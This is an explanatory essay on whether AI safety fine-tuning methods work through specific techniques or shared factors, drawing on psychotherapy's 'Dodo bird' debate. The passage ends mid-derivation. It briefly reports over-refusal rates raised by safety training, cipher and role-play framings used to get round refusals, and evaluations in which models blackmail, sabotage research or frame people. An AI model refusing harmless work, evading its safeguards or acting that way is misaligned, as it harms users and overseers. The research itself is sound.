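# Do safety fine-tuning gains come from specific techniques or from factors the methods share?

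## What are the methods, and what would it mean for them to share a cause?

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, often including requests for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further to act as an assistant and decline some requests. This training is called post-training, and the part aimed at preventing harm is called safety fine-tuning.

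Developers fine-tune models for safety in several established ways. They can show the model good answers to copy, reward it for answers that people prefer, have another model judge its answers by written principles, or train it to reason about a safety policy before it replies. Each method came with an explanation of why it works, and these explanations differ.

The resulting models still often behave alike. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, collected 144 refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o that included no reason and found that 72% were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had its own stock sentence, "I can't fulfill that request." In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), every model also refused more often on sensitive topics than on others, though OpenAI's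 o3 tended to refuse flatly and Anthropic's Claude models to explain their refusals.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put identical questions about protein design to 19 leading models, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models failed to refuse even the prompts that the researchers had included as cases for refusal. A commercial product's refusals also don't always come from training. Nearly all the refusals by Anthropic's models in that test carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues took as a sign that the access path rather than the model's weights produced them. Comparing finished products therefore reveals little about training methods, and one has to look instead at what the methods do.

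### What each method does to a model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses a harmful request that works well as an example for all the methods: "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?"

In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, a person writes a good response to a request, perhaps a polite refusal with a reason, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each word of that response more probable. The training examples include no bad answers. The hope is that a model trained to imitate enough good answers will produce similar ones for new requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used SFT on OpenAI's GPT-3 with about 13,000 prompts and responses written by hired labellers.

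**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the wifi request, such as one that names a hacking app and one that declines, and people rank them. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts for the rankings and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The usual recipe also penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, normally the SFT model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. One argument for RLHF is that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

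**Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) keeps the pairs of answers but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Training makes the refusal more probable and the hacking tip less probable, relative to the probabilities the reference model gives them. The update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective as RLHF and presented it as a simpler way to optimise that objective.

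**Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO).** Training takes a single stage and uses no reference model. The model is trained to imitate the refusal, as in SFT, with a small penalty for assigning a high probability to the hacking tip. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, showed why the penalty is needed by fine-tuning a model on preferred responses only. The probability of the rejected responses rose as well. They argue that plain SFT makes a whole kind of text more likely, including the bad answers.

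**Constitutional methods.** Bai and colleagues began with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking someone's wifi, it recommended an invented app. They asked it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it said that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. They then asked it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the idea. They trained a pretrained model on the original request paired with the rewritten answer. In a second stage, this new model wrote pairs of answers, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They trained a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, and the rest of the procedure was "exactly the same as RLHF". More recent versions add other training material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues,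 2026) describes training on documents that discuss Claude's constitution, followed by SFT and reinforcement learning.

**SFT on written reasoning.** In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), developers put the relevant safety policy before the wifi request and have a reasoning model work through the policy to an answer. They record the reasoning and the answer, delete the policy, and fine-tune the model to produce both from the request alone. They then use reinforcement learning with a reward model that has access to the policy. OpenAI says the method works because it teaches the model the rules and how to apply them, whereas other methods leave the model to infer the rules from labelled examples. Academic versions often keep only the fine-tuning step.

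The methods overlap a good deal. ORPO contains SFT, and the second half of Constitutional AI is RLHF with a different source of feedback. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the typical modern procedure as SFT followed by either reinforcement learning or DPO, so most developers combine methods.

### Each method is a package

In principle, a name such as "RLHF" refers to a training objective, the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. In practice, it also covers the choice of prompts, who or what writes and judges the responses, the starting model, and the length of training. Any of these can change without the others. The table lists the usual choices for each method, taken from the work that introduced or popularised it.

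| Method | Objective | Who writes the responses | Who judges them | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Imitate the response | Hired labellers | Nobody compares answers | Base model |
| RLHF | Score well on a reward model | The model in training | Labellers, through the reward model | SFT model |
| DPO | Prefer one answer to another, relative to a reference model | Usually the SFT model | People | SFT model |
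| ORPO | Imitate one answer, with a penalty on the other | Sources behind an existing dataset | Raters behind that dataset | Base model |
| Constitutional AI | Imitation, then a reward model | The model, revising its own drafts | A model for harm, people for helpfulness | Base model, then the SFT model |
| SFT on written reasoning | Imitate reasoning and answer, then a reward model | A reasoning model that can see the policy | A reward model that can see the policy | Reasoning model without safety training |

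An experiment that appears to compare two objectives may instead compare two rows of this table. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports results for SFT and DPO, but the SFT models learned from refusals in one dataset and the DPO models from preference pairs in another. This doesn't undermine the study's purpose, which was to compare ways of updating a model's weights under each objective, but a reader who used the results to compare SFT with DPO would be misled.

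The Constitutional AI experiments changed several things at once. Bai and colleagues kept the training prompts the same across their reinforcement learning runs, but the constitutional runs started from a model already fine-tuned on revised answers, while the RLHF runs started from a pretrained one. The standard for judging answers also changed. The older human labels used to train the RLHF models probably rewarded evasive answers, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged, whereas the people who scored the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained the objection. Some of the constitutional models' lead may come from that change of instructions.

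The amount of training is hard to equalise across methods. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared SFT with a reinforcement learning method on the same questions and with matched updates. SFT scored higher on the reasoning tests, but the paper warns against reading this as a general ranking because total computation and the amount of generated text still differed.

One better-controlled study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), ran PPO, DPO, ORPO and a fourth method, KTO, from one SFT model with shared data. However, Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to make a prior SFT stage unnecessary, so an ORPO run that starts from an SFT model is not quite the method they proposed.

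Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI tested safe-completions, a form of training that rewards the most helpful answer the policy allows, on a controlled pair of models. They changed only the type of safety training, and kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training data the same. This is a far cleaner test than their other comparison, between the commercial models o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many ways. However, the new safety training changed both the example answers and the reward, so the controlled comparison can show that the two changes together made a difference, but not which one was responsible.

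### What counts as a safety gain

Researchers measure safety with a few rates. The **unsafe rate** is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge, usually another model, marks as giving harmful help. When the requests are worded to get round a model's refusals, the same figure is called the **attack success rate**. For example, a test that asks for the wifi hack outright measures the unsafe rate, and one that asks for it in a simple cipher or as a line for a character in a play measures the attack success rate. In practice the two terms overlap, because popular test sets mix both kinds of request. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) is typical in using the test sets StrongREJECT, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, with the classifier Llama-Guard-3 as judge.

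A model that refused every request would score perfectly on both, so researchers also measure the **over-refusal rate**, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The usual test is XSTest, whose prompts are safe but superficially resemble unsafe ones. Safety methods can raise this rate substantially. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that two safety methods each brought a model to a perfect score on the simplest harmful requests, but raised its over-refusal rate from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other.

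These measures concern conversation. For models that act as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, the relevant measure is the **misalignment rate**, the share of test scenarios in which the model takes a seriously harmful action. Kutasov and colleagues averaged it over fictional scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) added cases of models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

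A **safety gain** is an improvement on one of these measures over a stated comparison model, and its size depends heavily on that model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three base models with SFT, SFT on written reasoning, and ORPO. On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B was 65.5% before any safety training, 34.3% after SFT and 1.2% after ORPO. ORPO's gain is therefore about 64 percentage points over the base model and 33 over SFT. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding rates were 33.3%, 7.4% and 3.8%, so ORPO's gain is about 30 points over the base model and less than four over SFT.

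The comparison also has to run every model in the same way. Qwen3 models can answer directly or think first, using the same weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that turning thinking on raised the unsafe rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter version from 31.7% to 40.8%. If two training methods were tested with different thinking settings, a gap of about nine points could be wrongly attributed to the methods.

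### Specific ingredients and common factors

Therapists have long disputed why different treatments seem to work about equally well, and two terms from psychotherapy research help to state the question here. A **specific ingredient** is a component that causes a method's effect, according to the method's own theory. For ORPO it is the penalty on rejected answers, and for SFT on written reasoning it is the reasoning about policy. A **common factor** is a cause of the effect that several methods share, regardless of their theories. Candidates include the base model, the safety data and the pull towards a reference model, but the last cannot explain everything because ORPO has no reference model.

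The same element could be both a specific ingredient and a common factor. Comparing better answers with worse ones, for example, is central to the theory behind DPO, but RLHF and ORPO also rely on it. A specific ingredient may also have no effect. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models produced somewhat more harmful revisions, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable.

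"Do the methods work for the same reason?" can then mean at least three things, and the literature often runs them together:

- Do the methods reach the same scores?
- Do the same components cause those scores?
- Does training change the same thing inside the model?

Two methods can reach the same safety score for different reasons. Suppose two developers start from the same base model, which has an unsafe rate of 40%. One uses SFT on a mixture of ordinary answers and refusals. The other uses SFT on the same mixture and then RLHF. Both finish at 5%. Each then repeats the training with the refusals removed from the mixture. The SFT model ends at 38%, because the refusals were the only part of its training that taught it to decline unsafe requests. The RLHF model ends at 6%, because raters still prefer refusals to hacking tips and the reward model is trained on their preferences. Both methods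 included the refusals, but only the SFT model depended on them for its low unsafe rate. A component that several methods share is therefore only a candidate for a common factor until someone removes it from each method and measures the effect.

Something similar happens with real models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten tool-using models in seven languages and found that when they responded to harmful requests without calling a tool, only 2.0% of their replies were harmful. In the audited Lao and Haitian Creole replies, the four closed commercial models always refused. The small open model Qwen-2.5-3B refused in about a fifth of cases, and most of its other replies showed that it had misunderstood or could not answer in the language. Safety training should not be credited when a reply is harmless for that reason.

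Evidence is mixed on whether different methods change a model's internals in the same way. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied SFT, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted answers. They found that all three made a similar small change to the weights, which separated unsafe requests from safe ones. Nguyen and colleagues compared SFT on written reasoning with ORPO on Qwen3-8B. The two models had similar attack success rates on StrongREJECT, 4.3% and 3.8%, but used different internal signals to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They were also trained on different sets of prompts, which may explain some of that difference. On WildJailbreak, their attack success rates were much further apart, at 36.6% and 18.8%.

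## What did psychotherapy research learn from the same question?

In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig noticed that therapists of rival schools all reported success. Each school credited its own techniques, but Rosenzweig suspected that every therapy also contained unrecognised factors "that may be even more important than those being purposely employed" (quoted by McAleavey and Castonguay in *The Process of Change in Psychotherapy*). He compared this to a race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, after which the Dodo announces that everybody has won and all must have prizes. Psychologists still call the claim that all therapies do about equally well the **Dodo bird verdict**.

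The verdict is only about results, but Rosenzweig also concluded something about causes, that therapies with equal results probably work through something they share. Researchers have argued for nearly ninety years about whether the results are equal and whether his conclusion would follow if they were.

### From the Dodo bird to the contextual model

Lester Luborsky and two co-authors revived the verdict in 1975, when they reported that several kinds of therapy had roughly equal outcomes across a range of disorders. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank had already proposed four possible shared causes in a 1961 book: a working relationship between patient and therapist, a setting that the patient associates with healing, a rationale that explains the patient's trouble, and procedures that follow from that rationale. Other writers proposed their own, and McAleavey and Castonguay describe a 1990 review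 that counted 89 different common factors in 50 publications, which suggests that people were using the term loosely.

The best-developed theory of this kind is Bruce Wampold's contextual model. As *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) describes it, patient and therapist first form a basic bond. Therapy then helps through three pathways: the patient has a relationship with a caring person, gains hope from a believable explanation and plan, and does something healthy because the treatment calls for it. Wampold contrasts this with what he calls the medical model, in which a technique works by repairing a particular deficit, as when cognitive therapy corrects a depressed patient's distorted thinking.

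In this model, therapy still needs a technique, but many different ones would work. A therapist can't offer a believable plan without having one, and the patient needs something to do. McAleavey and Castonguay go further and argue that common versus specific factors may be a false choice, since a common factor always reaches the patient through a particular treatment.

The two models make different predictions. If cognitive therapy works by correcting distorted thoughts, a version without that part should do worse. If it works mainly through a bond with the therapist, hope and healthy activity, a version without that part should do about as well, as long as patients still find it believable. Comparing cognitive therapy with a very different therapy can't test this, because the two differ in too many ways.

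### Taking a treatment apart

Researchers therefore began to vary one component at a time. In a **dismantling study**, they randomly assign patients to a full treatment or to the same treatment without one component. In an **additive study**, they compare an existing treatment with the same treatment plus a new component. In both designs, better outcomes with the component are good evidence that it helped, because the treatments are otherwise the same.

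The best-known dismantling study is Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996), *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*. Aaron Beck and his co-authors had an unusually explicit theory of how the treatment worked. They held that depression rests on deep negative beliefs, which they called core schemas, and that therapy works by changing them. The full treatment had three parts: behavioural activation, which gets patients doing more rewarding things; skills for catching and correcting automatic negative thoughts; and work on the core schemas.

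Jacobson and colleagues randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to behavioural activation alone, activation plus the thought-correcting skills, or the whole package. If Beck's theory were right, the whole package should have worked best. The three groups did about equally well at the end of treatment and at follow-up, and Jacobson and his colleagues later reported that activation alone was as effective as the other two treatments at preventing relapse over two years.

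Some people concluded from these results that activation was the active ingredient, and the trial helped revive interest in behavioural treatments for depression. Others took the results as evidence against specific ingredients in general. The trial can't show which conclusion is right, because all three groups received activation and none received only support and encouragement. Rehm (2009), in *Looking at the components of treatment for depression*, argued that the results don't necessarily mean that activation is the essential component. He also noted that patients tend to improve most in the early weeks of therapy, so whichever component comes first will look the most effective.

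The trial also does not show that Beck was wrong about what has to change in the patient. Someone who starts seeing friends again may stop believing that nobody likes them, without discussing the belief in therapy. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy*, a research agenda built around cognitive therapy for depression, argues that activation and the full package could both work by changing negative thinking, and that the existing trials had not measured the relevant changes carefully enough to tell. A component that proves unnecessary may be one of several ways to produce the same change.

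### What the pooled trials found

A single trial's result could be due to chance, so researchers pooled many trials. They expressed each result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. A *d* of 0.2 counts as small. In the table below, a positive figure means patients did better with the fuller treatment.

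| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Wampold | 27 comparisons of both designs | −0.20 | −0.54 to 0.15 |
| Bell and colleagues, end of treatment | 30 dismantling studies | 0.01 | −0.11 to 0.12 |
| Bell and colleagues, follow-up | 19 dismantling studies | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| Bell and colleagues, end of treatment | 34 additive studies | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
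| Bell and colleagues, follow-up | 32 additive studies | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.41 |

In *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, Ahn and Wampold (2001) searched the 1990 to 1999 issues of four journals and found 20 studies, with 27 comparisons between therapies with more and fewer components. On average, patients given fewer components did slightly better, though the difference was well within chance. Ahn and Wampold concluded that the components theorists considered important were not responsible for the benefits of therapy.

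Bell, Marcus and Goodlad repeated Ahn and Wampold's analysis in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (2013), with 66 studies and 3,244 participants. They also separated dismantling from additive designs, and measures of the problem under treatment from other measures, which Ahn and Wampold had combined. The table shows their results for the problem under treatment. Removing a component made no detectable difference, but adding one helped a little. The advantage seemed to grow after therapy ended, apparently because patients who had received the extra component kept improving while the others did not change.

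More therapy time doesn't explain the benefit of adding components. Bell and colleagues found practically the same effect at the end of treatment whether studies added sessions for the new component or kept the number of sessions equal. Whether the benefit grows over time is less certain. Cuijpers and colleagues report that a later reanalysis with methods designed for repeated measurements did not reproduce the long-term effect.

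Cuijpers and colleagues also describe their own group's meta-analysis of 16 component studies on depression in adults. The full treatments did better than the reduced ones by 0.21, a small but statistically significant difference. But the group was unwilling to conclude much from it, because only one study had a low risk of bias and all but one were far too small.

### Why the numbers did not settle it

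The most basic problem is that the trials are too small. Patients who receive an active treatment do better than patients on a placebo by about 0.48 standard deviations on average. Bell and colleagues calculated that if a single component accounts for half of that, or 0.24, researchers need more than 250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. The studies in their meta-analysis averaged 23 per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of 0.84 or more, which is larger than the usual advantage of an entire treatment over a placebo. A typical dismantling study could therefore remove something valuable and still find no significant difference.

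Pooling studies is the standard response to this, and it helps. The confidence interval for Bell and colleagues' dismantling studies runs from −0.11 to 0.12, so removing a component can't have done much harm on average. But the average combines very different components. Ten of the 30 studies tested the eye movements in EMDR, a treatment for trauma in which patients follow a moving object with their eyes while recalling the event. Others tested relaxation, breathing exercises or social support. The average could be near zero even if a few of these components were vital and the rest useless.

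Ahn and Wampold anticipated this objection. They replied that if some components mattered and others didn't, results would vary more from study to study than chance would produce, but they did not. They also argued that an occasional positive result should count as chance unless someone replicates it. The statistical test for this extra variation between studies has little power when the studies are small, as Ahn and Wampold acknowledged, which weakens their reply. For example, in trials of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) against supportive therapy, Cuijpers and colleagues estimated that 27% of the variation was due to real differences between studies, which counts as low, but the confidence interval ran from 0% to 59%.

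Combining different outcomes can also hide an effect. A technique for stopping panic attacks might do nothing for a patient's self-esteem, and averaging the two measures would make it look half as useful. In Bell and colleagues' additive studies, the long-term benefit was 0.28 for the problem under treatment, which was statistically significant, and 0.14 for other outcomes, which was not.

Researchers' preferences may matter more than any of this. Studies tend to favour the treatment that the researchers prefer, which is called the **allegiance effect**. Cuijpers and colleagues cite a review of 29 meta-analyses in which researchers' allegiance correlated with outcomes at 0.26, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.54. That is more than twice the plausible contribution of a single component. Allegiance might also help explain why additive and dismantling studies disagree. People usually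 add a component because they believe in it, but Bell and colleagues thought many of the EMDR studies looked like attempts to debunk the eye movements.

Defenders of the Dodo bird verdict have used allegiance to explain away trials in which one therapy beats another. The correlation between allegiance and outcome can't justify that alone, since researchers may also come to prefer a treatment because it works. Nobody has established how allegiance operates. Researchers might give their favoured treatment better-trained therapists or more supervision. Cuijpers and colleagues also mention some evidence linking allegiance to poor trial methods, such as letting assessors know which treatment a patient received. If that is the explanation, the effect might disappear from well-run trials.

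Researchers have a similar argument about weak comparison treatments. Some trials compare the researchers' favoured therapy with one that nobody expected to work, such as sessions in which the therapist listens but is not allowed to offer any real help. Wampold therefore insisted on comparing only "bona fide" therapies, meaning those with a psychological basis that trained therapists deliver and professionals offer as real treatments. One meta-analysis had found CBT superior to other therapies for depression, but when Wampold and colleagues separated the bona fide therapies from the rest, CBT had no advantage over the bona fide ones. Some differences remain even between bona fide therapies. Cuijpers and colleagues point to a meta-analysis in which EMDR beat CBT for post-traumatic stress, with an effect size of 0.43.

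Analysts make so many decisions that they can reach different verdicts from much the same literature. In a University of Ottawa doctoral thesis, *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, Sanders (2026) examines how these decisions affect the conclusions and runs a new meta-analysis in several ways. One difficulty is that a trial comparing therapy A with therapy B has no natural positive direction. If an analyst assigns signs at random, real differences cancel out in the average and can be detected only from the spread of the results. If the analyst ignores the signs and averages the sizes of the differences, the result is positive even when the therapies are identical, because chance produces some difference in every trial.

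Sanders tried both, and also compared CBT with other families of therapy in the ordinary way. Ignoring direction, the average difference was 0.27 between any two treatments and 0.24 between two of the same family, such as two kinds of CBT. The difference between CBT and other families was 0.15. Some of the 0.27 must be noise, for the reason just given, and most of the trials had a high risk of bias. Still, the results don't fit either side's view well. Particular treatments seem to differ somewhat, contrary to the Dodo bird verdict, but a treatment's family is a poor guide to how well it works.

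### From equal results to a shared cause

Even if better trials showed that all therapies are equally effective, Rosenzweig's conclusion about causes wouldn't follow. Cuijpers and colleagues argue that different therapies could lead to the same result in different ways. Depression affects how people think, what they do and how they get on with others, and each of these affects the rest. One therapist might begin with a patient's thoughts and another with a different patient's marriage, and both patients might recover fully through different chains of events.

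A dismantling study with a null result has a related weakness. Bell and colleagues note that both groups in such a study receive specific ingredients, so equal outcomes can't show that common factors caused the improvement. Showing that would require a group that received only the common factors. A positive result is easier to interpret because it directly supports an effect of the component that differed between the groups.

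The evidence for common factors is no better. Patients who get on well with their therapist tend to recover more, but recovering may also make it easier to get on with the therapist. Cuijpers and colleagues list the evidence needed to show that a factor causes recovery, including that it changes before the outcome does, that more of it has a larger effect, and that experiments support it. They conclude that no factor, common or specific, has met this standard.

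Attempts to divide the credit into percentages have also been unreliable. A pie chart published in 1992 attributed 30% of patients' improvement to common factors, 15% to specific techniques, 15% to placebo effects and 40% to events outside therapy. Clinicians often cite it, but the figures were rough impressions from the literature. Cuijpers and an earlier group of co-authors estimated the shares from trials of supportive counselling and got broadly similar results, with about 17% for specific techniques, but they warned that researcher allegiance had heavily influenced the underlying comparison.

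### Testing several components at once

In *Research strategies to discern active psychological therapy components*, Leijten, Weisz and Gardner found 208 studies of therapy components and called for a renewed emphasis on experiments. Researchers can address the problems of dismantling studies with a **factorial experiment**, in which they test combinations of components. Every participant contributes to the estimate for every component, so the trial needs far fewer people than a separate study of each would. Researchers can also see whether one component changes the effect of another. Online therapy has made such trials practical, because software can give hundreds of people exactly the combination they are assigned.

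Watkins, Newbold and colleagues (2023) report a British trial called IMPROVE-2 in *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*. They divided internet CBT into seven components, including activity scheduling, thought challenging, relaxation and self-compassion training. Each component can be present or absent, which gives 128 combinations. The researchers assigned 767 adults with depression to a balanced selection of 32 combinations, so that about half the participants received each component. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* lists the combinations in full.

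Participants improved by almost eight points on average on a 27-point depression questionnaire. Hardly any of the improvement depended on which components they received. At the end of treatment, the largest benefit from any of six components was 0.09 points, and the 90% confidence interval ruled out a benefit much above half a point. The exception was absorption training, which helps people become immersed in enjoyable activities. It showed no benefit at the end of treatment but a gain of about half a point six months later. Watkins and colleagues suggested that people improved mainly because depression often lifts by itself, all the components shared features such as structure and active planning, and participants expected to get better.

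This null result is much more informative than one from a study with 23 patients per group. However, all 32 groups received at least one component, and a typical participant received three or four. The trial therefore shows that adding a component such as thought challenging to a few others makes little difference, but not what that component would do alone.

A larger trial in Japan, RESiLIENT, included people who received a single component and people who received none. *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (2025) reports the results for 3,936 adults, divided into 12 groups, whose symptoms were too mild for a diagnosis of major depression. Five groups each learned a different skill from the app: behavioural activation, cognitive restructuring (correcting negative thoughts), problem solving, assertiveness or better sleep habits. Four groups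 learned activation plus one of the other skills. The remaining three were comparison groups: one waited six weeks for treatment, one read general health information, and one filled in a weekly mood questionnaire.

All five skills worked against every comparison group, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on which group the researchers used. Activation beat waiting by 0.63, health information by 0.48 and the weekly questionnaire by 0.29, so the same six weeks with the same app could look like a fairly strong treatment or a modest one. The researchers advise against using waiting lists as the comparison in trials meant to confirm that a therapy works.

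The results for pairs of skills are even more useful for anyone planning to study a treatment's individual components. The table shows the improvement in depression after six weeks, again as an effect size.

| Skills learned | Benefit over waiting | Benefit over weekly questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.29 |

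If a dismantling study began with both skills, removing cognitive restructuring would not reduce the effect, and the researchers might well conclude that restructuring was inert. Removing activation instead would reduce the effect by about 0.1, which is too small for a study of ordinary size to detect. Yet each skill works when people learn it alone. Because the two overlap, either largely makes up for the absence of the other, and a dismantling study can detect only what a component adds to the components that remain.

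Part of that overlap doesn't come from the skills. Everyone who used the app to learn a skill also monitored their mood and received encouraging emails, and learning two skills doesn't double those benefits. The researchers estimated this shared effect at 0.18 after six weeks. By week 26 it had disappeared, while the effects of the skills had held steady or grown, and people who had learned two skills were now slightly better off than people who had learned one. An experimenter who stopped at six weeks would have overestimated the long-term importance of common factors. The group has since followed participants for a year, and Kyoto University (2026) reports that the app helped prevent the onset of major depression.

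The skills also differed in which problems they helped with. Only the groups that learned better sleep habits had less insomnia than the group that read health information. The researchers present this as evidence against the Dodo bird verdict, and it is persuasive for insomnia. But participants rated their own symptoms and knew what they were learning, and the analysis at 26 weeks was not part of the original plan.

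IMPROVE-2 and RESiLIENT measured different effects, which may be why their findings on whether the components of CBT matter seem to conflict. In IMPROVE-2, Watkins and colleagues measured what a component adds to several others, in people with more severe depression who also had an online therapist. RESiLIENT could measure the effect of a component on its own. If the components overlap as much as the table suggests, we would expect small effects in IMPROVE-2, but the differences in patients and therapist support could also explain them.

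### What carries over to AI training

If a developer removes one stage of safety training and sees no change, the stage may be useless, or another stage may do the same job. The same ambiguity arises in dismantling studies of psychotherapy. Refusal examples and a reward model that favours refusals can overlap, much as behavioural activation and cognitive restructuring do. Developers can distinguish a redundant stage from a useless one by testing each stage alone as well as removing it from the full set.

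The choice of comparison matters here too. ORPO's gain for Qwen3-8B was far smaller over SFT than over the base model, just as the benefit of activation halved when the researchers replaced the waiting list with a questionnaire. Allegiance is also a concern, because the people who test a new training method often invented it.

AI researchers have large advantages over psychotherapy researchers, however. No two patients are alike, and a patient can't go back to being untreated and start again. Random assignment evens out the differences between patients only on average, which is the main reason a trial needs hundreds of people. A developer can copy a model exactly and apply a different method to each copy. The finished models will still vary somewhat because training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, but the developer can measure that variation by repeating each run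 with different random seeds.

A model also doesn't improve by itself. Watkins and colleagues could not tell how many of their participants would have recovered without therapy. A developer who sets aside an untrained copy knows how the model would have behaved without training, because the copy's weights stay the same until someone changes them. Leaving a copy untrained, or training it without the supposedly active part, raises no ethical difficulty.

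Researchers can also record a model's internal signals at any point in training, alter them and see whether its behaviour changes. This lets them test more directly whether two methods work through the same mechanism, which has been difficult in therapy trials. A therapist has to infer from interviews and questionnaires whether a patient's beliefs changed before the depression lifted.

The common factors in psychotherapy, such as a patient's hope of recovery and trust in the therapist, have no counterpart in SFT or DPO. Even if Wampold is entirely right about therapy, that gives no reason to think that AI training methods share a cause. Likewise, proof that behavioural activation works through its own specific ingredient would not show whether DPO does. Whether AI training methods share a cause has to be tested by experiments on those methods.

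## Why might different methods end in the same place?

Methods that look different may produce similar results because their best solutions are mathematically similar. Under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO have exactly the same best solution, and one form of SFT comes close to it. Real training departs from those conditions in several ways, some of which can make a model less safe.

### The target of RLHF

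RLHF trains a model to earn a high reward without moving far from its reference model. For a single request, let y be a possible response, π₀(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and π(y) the probability that the trained model gives it. The reward model assigns the response a score, r(y). Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

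The average is over responses that the trained model generates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained model gives more probability to responses that the reference model rarely gives. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence from the reference model.

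This objective has a single best solution, π⋆:

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each response's new probability is its reference probability times exp(r(y)/β), divided by Z, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective in place of r(y) makes π₀ cancel, which leaves:

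β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π⋆, so the objective is highest there. Maximising the RLHF objective is therefore the same as minimising the divergence from one fixed target, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

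Suppose that, given a harmful request, the reference model complies with probability 0.6, refuses bluntly with probability 0.1 and gives a safe, helpful answer with probability 0.3. The reward is 0 for complying and 1 for either safe response, and β is 0.5. The multiplier is then exp(0) = 1 for complying and exp(2) ≈ 7.39 for each safe response. The products are 0.60, 0.74 and 2.22, which total 3.56. Dividing each product by that total gives final probabilities of about 0.17, 0.21 and 0.62.

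Even at the optimum, this model complies with about one harmful request in six, because moving further would increase the penalty more than the reward. Halving β to 0.25 would cut compliance to under 3%.

The blunt refusal is a third as likely as the helpful answer both before and after training. Both get the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and preserves the reference model's 1:3 ratio. If users like how helpful the finished model is when it declines, that is mostly because of the reference model, not RLHF.

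### How DPO reaches the same target

The formula for π⋆ also works backwards. If a and b are two responses to the same request, the difference between their rewards is:

r(a) − r(b) = β log(π⋆(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π⋆(b)/π₀(b))

Z has cancelled, which is useful because computing it would mean adding up a term for every possible response.

To learn rewards from comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the reward difference with the right-hand side of the equation above. For a pair in which the rater preferred a, DPO then minimises:

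−log σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b)))

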